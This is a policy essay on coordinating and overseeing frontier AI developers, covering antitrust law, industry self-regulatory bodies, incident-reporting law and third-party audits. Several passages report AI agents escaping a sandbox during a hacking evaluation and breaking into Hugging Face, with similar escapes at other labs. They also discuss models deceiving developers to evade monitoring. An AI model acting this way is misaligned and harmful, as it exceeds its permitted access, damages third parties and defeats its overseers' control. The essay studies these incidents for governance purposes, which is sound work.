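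Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or could check the new one, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. But there is some evidence for the delay, since Anthropic had told prospective investors in an October stock market filing that it was postponing training by more than a month. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the claim deserves more trust than it would in an essay.

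Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, and thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI released two more during these months. These releases don't prove that anyone broke a promise, because Amodei had asked for slower progress in capabilities and had not set a limit on releases. A rival watching the market could therefore learn little about whether other developers had slowed down.

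In November, OpenAI proposed a measure that was easier to check. It published data on how its models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a falling figure indicates progress. Companies could compare these figures if they agreed on a test text and counting method. But the data cover pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and would miss gains from the kind of later training that produced o1.

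In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress to make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has voluntarily adopted. The difference is roughly what one would expect from a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which will accept a large burden only if its rivals must bear it too. Amodei writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Eleven weeks after his first essay, according to Ya Libnan, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

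### What competition law allows

Developers could violate antitrust law by signing a binding contract to slow down together. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition. To a customer, a promise among rivals to release weaker models or delay releases can look like a cartel's promise to produce less.

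A lawsuit illustrated this risk within days of the first essay. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026), published on 21 September, reports the claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. This is only an allegation, but it gives companies a reason to be careful about how they respond to each other's proposals.

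American officials distinguish between cooperation on safety and coordination on business decisions. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the two federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. That statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, the capabilities of their models or the timing of releases. In Europe, Huijts similarly distinguishes safety cooperation from coordination that limits output or protects established companies. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they don't hinder new competitors.

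Applied to AI developers, these distinctions suggest the following rough ranking:

| What the companies do | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Share technical details of attacks and defences | Low, if they leave out prices, customers and product plans |
| Publish their own safeguards and test results, and decide alone when to release | Low, if the decisions really are independent |
| Develop a common safety test | Moderate, and higher if newcomers cannot afford it or use it |
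| Jointly refuse to deal with a developer that breaks the standard | High, especially if the target is a competitor |
| Agree on release dates, a limit on capabilities or the length of a pause | High |

The safer kinds of cooperation can raise companies' confidence in each other, which may be enough in an assurance game. They carry no penalty, so they can't solve a prisoner's dilemma. The boycott that enforces the rules in Hadfield and Weingast's model would be among the riskiest options if competing developers organized it. Customers who independently decide to stop buying from a developer face much less risk.

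Opinions differ on whether developers need an exemption. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people inside the companies are genuinely concerned that working with rivals could attract regulators' scrutiny, and quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July to create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. It may not cover an agreement to slow development.

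Officials have also been sceptical. Mondaq quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that existing law already allows legitimate safety work. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. Companies can also submit a plan to the department for review before they carry it out. A narrow plan that lists what they will and won't share has a better chance than a general request to cooperate on safety.

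A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid most of these problems, because companies could comply without making an agreement. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities, and describes four versions, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to test and pause. It names antitrust law as an obstacle, which matters most for the two versions in which developers agree among themselves to pause.

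Legislation can still harm competition. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" and said that large laboratories could absorb its fixed costs while companies with many small custom models could not. Congress could meet part of this objection by applying the waiting period only to developers above a high spending threshold, as the FRONTIER Act does when it requires developers to hire a verifier. Companies above the threshold would then have to trust that no smaller developer could overtake them while they waited.

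## Industry bodies that police their members

Companies in an industry can set up a private body to police themselves without waiting for Congress. They fund it, agree to follow its safety standard, and let it check on them. The body has trouble punishing members that break a requirement, because they help fund it and can often leave. Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers in the United States have all had such bodies, with very different powers and results.

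### Nuclear operators

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident at any one plant could have turned the public against all of them.

INPO regularly sends teams, including engineers on loan from other utilities, to inspect each plant. It keeps the plants' grades confidential but shows them to the utilities' chief executives at a closed meeting, so an executive whose plant has done badly has to face peers who know it. A bad grade can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, since the insurer that the utilities jointly own takes the grades into account.

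If none of this works, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its own assessment of a member. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. The nuclear industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not usually lose customers to a neighbour, but an AI developer that delays a model might lose customers to a competitor.

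### Chemical manufacturers

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

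The codes required companies to run certain programmes but did not specify results. One called for the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

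King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used the reports on toxic emissions that plants must file with the federal government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size:

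E\* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the plant's size, measured by its number of employees. King and Lenox estimated the other coefficients separately for each line of business and each year. A plant's score was the gap between its actual emissions and E\*, put on a common scale. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more. A company counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

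The companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, this gap was no longer statistically significant. But that method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 companies. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed members down.

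The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during these years. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about the same rate. This may be because the programme directed public pressure at the companies outside it.

Members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully in 1990 than non-members did. The study did not measure accidents, which the programme might have reduced. The study's statistical models accounted for only a small part of the differences in how much companies improved.

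King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A company with a bad record could join, tell the public that it followed the industry's codes, and change little. After an accident, it could cite its membership as evidence that it had not been negligent. Dirtier companies might also have joined because they had the most to learn, but then they would probably have improved faster after joining.

Responsible Care alone cannot show what penalties would have achieved. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in 2003 and found evidence that a programme can avoid attracting the worst polluters if it is able and willing to expel members that break its rules. In a later review, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), Lenox treats this attraction of poor performers as one of three main obstacles to self-regulation. The others are companies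 that join but make no effort and companies that benefit from the industry's better reputation without joining.

The chemical industry eventually changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the study that a new management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme. He writes that effective programmes tend to have pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules.

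### Stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, licenses individual brokers and settles disputes. Its members' fees pay for it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

FINRA gets its power to punish from federal securities law. The law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to an association registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which in practice means FINRA. It also requires the association to be able to fine, suspend and expel its members. An expelled firm therefore loses most of its business. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules before they take effect, and firms can appeal FINRA's punishments to the SEC and then to a federal court.

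Compulsory membership matters because a voluntary body cannot collect a fine larger than membership is worth. Suppose a developer called Arden can earn $40 million by cutting short a test and launching early, and belonging to an industry body is worth $5 million to it in reputation and shared research. If the body demands a fine of $10 million, Arden will quit, so the body cannot deter it. But if Arden had to be a member to sell its models in the United States, where it earns $300 million, it would pay a fine of $60 million to stay, which is more than it would gain by launching early.

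Even with this power, FINRA may be too lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms would rather pay them occasionally than spend enough on compliance. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved the label, though SLCG is not a neutral observer, since it advises firms that litigate over securities.

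### How AI developers compare

Four conditions help to explain the differences between these bodies.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | FINRA | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's failure hurts the others | Strongly | Yes, mainly through public opinion | Partly | Partly |
| Someone can measure performance | Yes, by inspecting plants | Emissions, but little else | Largely, from trading records and complaints | Only for some hazards |
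| Exclusion is costly | Yes | Hardly | Yes, by law | No |
| A public agency can step in | NRC | No agency enforced the codes | SEC | Some can, but none enforces an industry body's rules |

AI developers share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, legislators proposed rules for all frontier developers. The opinion blog AI Central traces much of September's activity, including a planned Senate bill, to that one breach. Nash observed that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

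But AI developers also compete on safety. If OpenAI has an accident, Anthropic may face new rules but also gain customers and recruits. And a body that exists to protect its members' reputation may try to improve public opinion instead of reducing the danger. King and Lenox raise this problem with Responsible Care. They contrast polluting companies, which suffer only if people notice, with fishermen, who soon have fewer fish to catch if they overfish. An AI industry body could similarly publish reassuring reports about its members while their models became harder to control.

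Measuring performance is harder in AI than in the chemical industry. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because the law required companies to report their emissions, and they say such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no comparable record of how often AI models evade their developers' controls. Developers report some serious incidents, but they don't always know what their own agents have done.

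A developer also loses little by staying outside the industry body. According to TechCentral, xAI is the only major frontier laboratory that does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the existing industry association, and it still sells its models. Competitors who agreed to shut out such a company would risk an antitrust case. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules also limited the penalties available to the chemical industry's association.

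The US government has shown that it can stop a model, but not in a way an industry body could rely on. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls within days of their launch, after researchers at Amazon got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was but had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said followed no rules or protocol.

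Fear of another shutdown might persuade developers to join a body that promised orderly testing, but it would give them little reason to obey that body unless following its rules made a shutdown less likely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could back up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body, because it read the institute's assessments and could inspect the same plants. The Commerce Department had no such arrangement with the AI industry.

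### The Hassabis proposal

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes a new body modeled on FINRA. The body would have federal oversight and a board that includes independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. TechCentral reports that independent members would be in the majority. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a great deal of computing power.

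The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model scoring above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. The body would test these models for abilities in cyberattacks and biology, for deception, and for attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every three months. At first it would consult the developers when writing them, and later it would create its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, which would spare most start-ups and universities.

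Developers would begin by submitting models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". Taken literally, this phrase sets a maximum, so a developer could comply by submitting a model the evening before release. Kahn describes the same proposal as a period of at least 30 days, which would be a real constraint because it would leave a month for testing.

The move to compulsory testing is vaguer still. Hassabis writes that it could follow quickly once the testing procedure has proved "effective and robust", but he doesn't set a date or say who would decide. Kahn quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the system mandatory. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued that international financial bodies had succeeded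 because ignoring their rules had consequences, and that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard".

The benchmarks could also create a problem once testing can block a release. A developer near a threshold might then be tempted to hold its model's score down, as Arden was with its virology test. While testing is voluntary, a developer might instead welcome the title of frontier laboratory, and Hassabis expects its prestige to attract members.

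A body like this could still pay more than a government department and revise its tests faster. CAISI, the federal centre that already evaluates models, lost its director in July after about three months. The administration had earlier replaced its first choice for director because he had once worked for Anthropic. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the administration was also considering an independent regulator of this kind in July. Kahn cites reports that the SEC would supervise it.

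Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency instead, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the main difference is that Amodei's agency could block a dangerous model from the day it opened, while Hassabis's body would have to begin with volunteers. An agency would not depend on developers' goodwill, but Congress would have to create it and keep it well staffed. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, had ruled out an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI.

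Congress could combine the two plans by requiring frontier developers to join the private body and giving an agency the power to review its rules and stop a release. The private body would provide the testers, and the agency would impose the penalties that Responsible Care lacked. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy similarly stress in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the SEC supervises FINRA. Without such supervision, a body that copied only FINRA's funding and its name for members would be more like the chemical association.

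### What existed by December 2026

Hassabis had hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had at first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The body's reported name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

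Without that oversight, the new authority would lack the compulsory membership that makes FINRA's penalties work. Its members could leave if they disliked a finding, and nobody could require Meta or xAI to join. In early December, the authority still appeared to be a plan.

The White House accord became somewhat more concrete. Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*) reports that in October the president's new AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December the task force met the six signatories to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies also committed to have minimum internal standards for their controls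 by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

The dates make it possible to check compliance with part of the accord, which the original text did not. Anyone with access to the contracts can see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. Each company still decides how demanding its minimum is, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a date.

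Ten AI companies and six governments backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November, promising some independent testing, early warnings, and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

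The other effort came from a stock exchange. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes proposed rules that would require an independent examination every year and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. American exchanges already enforce their own rules under the SEC's supervision, so the exchange's legal authority is closer to FINRA's than the three developers' is. But an exchange can normally bind only the companies listed on it, and a company that objects can list elsewhere.

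### Who pays for stricter rules

Large developers might use an industry body, or a stricter law, to burden smaller competitors. In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to the largest companies writing them.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. The company wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

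Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said such rules could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made a similar argument to Governor Newsom a year earlier, saying that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not. For example, if monitoring cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 4 percent for one just above SB 53's $500 million threshold.

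Kimura answers the objection by saying that the rules might protect OpenAI from competitors and also protect the public from its models. OpenAI's proposal addressed a real gap, because its agents had escaped during testing, when rules about released models may not apply. OpenAI also said that its new safeguards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company in that position would want its rivals to bear the same costs whether it hoped to weaken them or only feared falling behind, as in the two-company game between Arden and Corran. Its motives are therefore weak evidence of whether the requirement is a good one.

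Adding monitoring to SB 53's heavier duties would not burden a company below the law's revenue threshold unless California lowered the threshold or the company grew past it. The cost would fall hardest on a company just above the threshold. Legislators could reduce that burden by phasing in the monitoring as revenue rises, but a small company with a dangerous model would then have weaker monitoring for longer.

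AI Central argues that some open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to run, could not accept outside evaluators because they have no central organization to host them. This may be true of a loose group of volunteers, but not of Meta or Mistral, which have offices, employees and computers that an evaluator could visit.

Smaller members of an industry body also need a chance to object to its rules, because the largest members may write the tests. When FINRA proposes a rule, the SEC normally publishes it for comment, and a small brokerage can object before the SEC decides. A smaller developer such as Cohere would have no such chance under the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned, unless those three companies chose to provide one.

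## Checking whether a developer complied

Whoever writes the rules, someone has to find out what each developer did. Suppose California's attorney general wants to know whether Arden gave its outside testers the twenty days it promised. She can read what Arden has published, wait for it to report an accident, rely on an auditor or an evaluator working inside the company, or hear from an employee. Arden has some control over what she learns from each of these sources.

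### Published reports

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and describing how much outside evaluators were involved. The report puts the developer's account on record, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Arden wrote that its testers had twenty days when their contract showed eight, the attorney general could act on the false statement without having to prove how much testing was enough.

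Arden could also leave the number out. SB 53 lets developers black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, although they must explain what kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They accept that some secrecy is legitimate, since details of a safeguard can help people get around it.

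These reports accompany a release, so they cover little of what happens before it. Kodama and Chen describe a separate duty for models used inside the company. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This means a developer that has done little assessment will have little to report, unless its own framework promised more.

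### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its models had probably carried out the attack.

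SB 53's fifteen-day reporting deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident". The statute defines four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

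The attack is not known to have injured anyone, which rules out the first and third kinds. For the second, the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the break-in did nothing on that scale. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a judge would probably agree on this. The wording was clear ("transparent", in Diver's terms) but not "congruent", because it left out an event that the public would expect a law on AI safety to cover.

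The fourth kind is less clear. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and KQED reports that this exclusion covers the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so a lawyer for the state could have argued that the exclusion did not apply. The lawyer would then have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the incident below the reporting threshold.

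OpenAI therefore had no obligation under SB 53 to disclose the attack, but it did so anyway. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. An official who had assumed from the companies' earlier silence that models were staying inside their test environments would have been wrong. Even incidents that developers must report to the state can stay hidden from the public, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law.

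### Proposals to widen incident reporting

OpenAI's August request to extend SB 53 included wording to close the gap. Constantin quotes the wording as covering conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This closely matches the Hugging Face attack, but the wording might not cover an agent that deleted another company's files without reading them, or one that sabotaged OpenAI's own monitoring.

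California's legislature finished its session on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI published the request. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, which reviews the main bills from that session, lists no amendment to SB 53. In November, the expert group that Governor Newsom had convened recommended that developers report more kinds of incidents and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The shorter deadline would have made no difference in July, because it would apply only to incidents that meet the definition.

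These recommendations have no legal force until legislators adopt them, and the definition appeared unchanged in early December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

The EU's Code comes closer to covering such an attack. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. They must also explain the root cause, send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that. As with the Act, lawyers could dispute whether these requirements cover a model still in testing.

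In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers' reports include near misses, meaning failures that could have caused harm but did not. They note that existing databases of AI incidents mostly record harm that has already happened. Under their proposal, developers would send information about risks and safeguards to governments, independent experts and other developers, but only governments would see commercially sensitive details of how a company trains its models. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. This gives companies a reason to join, though a company with an embarrassing failure may prefer to go without the others' reports rather than disclose it.

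A drafter could combine these ideas in one requirement for Arden:

> Arden tells the state within 72 hours of learning that one of its models has entered a computer system without the owner's permission. This includes entries that happen during testing and entries that cause no damage.

Engineers and lawyers would seldom disagree about what this wording means. It would also make Arden report trivial events, such as an agent opening a web page that its owner forgot to protect. Arden could list those once a month, but then the drafter would have to define "trivial". No wording helps until Arden notices what its model has done, and in July the victim noticed before Arden did.

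### Four levels of audit

An auditor can check a developer's compliance without waiting for the developer to notice or report anything. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the company's claims about safety and security and compares its systems and practices with the relevant standards.

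They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor can examine | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, with some filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
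| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; about $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of test logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff; safety decisions as the company makes them; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
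| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the computer chips and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and funders soon invested heavily in the methods. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Brundage works for AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, and the group describes its cost figures as loose estimates. Even if AAL-2 cost $2 million, twice their estimate, that would be only 0.4 percent of annual revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold.

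An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public models would probably have missed the danger in July, because it would not have covered an internal test of an unreleased one. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for cases where an auditor examines a company's best-known product and overlooks a riskier system elsewhere. An AAL-2 auditor could have asked about earlier escapes and interviewed the engineers who ran the tests, and an AAL-3 auditor could have monitored the tests.

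### What an auditor can judge without a clear requirement

An AAL measures how sure the auditor is of her findings, so she can report at a high AAL that a company's safeguards are poor. She can also be sure of every fact and still be unable to decide whether the company complied. If Arden promises only "appropriate outside testing" in its framework, an auditor working at AAL-4 could prove that the testers had eight days, but she would still have to judge whether that was appropriate.

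This is common under SB 53, which leaves most of the details to each developer's framework. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits of whether large developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give auditing firms time to grow. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, legislators removed the audits to address opponents' concerns. The audits would have made it harder for developers to secretly break precise promises, but would have done little about promises too vague to require anything specific.

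Brundage and colleagues recognize that auditing depends on having meaningful standards. They would let auditors choose some of the measurements and compare a company with the best practice in its industry. Arden's auditor might then decide that careful companies allow twenty days. But another auditor might accept ten, and Arden would have a reason to hire that one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standardized terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

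An auditor is useful even without a substantive requirement, because she can check whether a developer's statements are true. At AAL-2, for example, she repeats a sample of the company's own tests to see whether they give the published results. She can also report the number of days and let customers or legislators judge it. However, Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors easily drift towards what is most legible rather than what is most dangerous. If Arden has precise rules for virology and vague ones for deception, an auditor may spend most of her time on virology.

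California's November report proposes that the state set baseline requirements for all frontier developers. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed private verifiers would turn these requirements into test procedures and give the state their unredacted findings. The verifiers would still have to interpret general wording, but the state could see how each one did so and correct any that were too lenient.

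### How many records to check

Auditors rarely have time to read everything, so they check a sample. Suppose that Arden has thousands of test records and that 10 percent of them show a lapse, such as a missing signature. If an auditor picks n records at random, the probability that she finds at least one lapse is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If a tenth of Arden's records have lapses, she has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one by checking 5 records, and an 88 percent chance by checking 20. She needs to check 29 for a 95 percent chance. If she checks 20 and finds nothing, she can't conclude that Arden has no lapses, because a company with lapses in a tenth of its records would pass that check about one time in eight.

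Rarer lapses are much harder to find. If only 1 percent of the records show a lapse, an auditor who checks 20 has an 18 percent chance of finding one, and she would have to check 299 to raise that chance to 95 percent. A sample of 20 would almost certainly miss a single escape in 10,000 test runs. Random checks therefore suit routine duties such as signing results and keeping records. To find a rare but serious event, the auditor needs software that monitors every run, or someone who can tell her where to look.

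The calculation also holds only if the auditor chooses from a complete list. If Arden chooses the records, or leaves those that show a lapse off the list, the auditor's chance of finding one can fall to zero. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking a company's records of computing power against the work it has declared. If Arden's computers were busy for a week that is missing from its test records, the auditor knows that the records are incomplete.

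Finally, the auditor has to report what she finds. If she hid half of her discoveries to keep a client happy, she would report a lapse only 44 percent of the time after checking 20 records, which is only slightly more often than an honest auditor who checked five.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured how much it matters who hires the auditor. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the state's regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

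The experiment by Duflo and colleagues ran for two years and covered 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the others with the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, rather than letting plants choose their own as before, and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Independent engineers later repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

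Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

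Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the common fund or the repeat visits. It does show that auditors can behave very differently when a client can no longer replace them for an unwelcome result. An AI developer's auditors face a similar temptation to avoid unwelcome results if the developer can refuse to hire them again.

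Gujarat's auditors measured smoke against a numerical limit, so an engineer with the same equipment could easily expose a false report by returning to the chimney and getting a different reading. If an auditor certifies that Arden's testing was "appropriate", however, a second auditor may disagree even if both are honest. Repeat visits would work for AI requirements with a number, a date or a countable result, such as the twenty days or the ten useful answers in the redrafted OpenAI clause.

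The market is also much smaller than Gujarat's, which had hundreds of plants. There are only a few frontier developers and a few organizations able to examine their models. A random draw from three auditors would still stop Arden from choosing the friendliest, but each auditor would expect to audit Arden again soon and might want to stay on good terms. Arden would also have to show its most valuable secrets to people it had not picked, so the draw would need strict rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

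### Who picks, pays and licenses the checker

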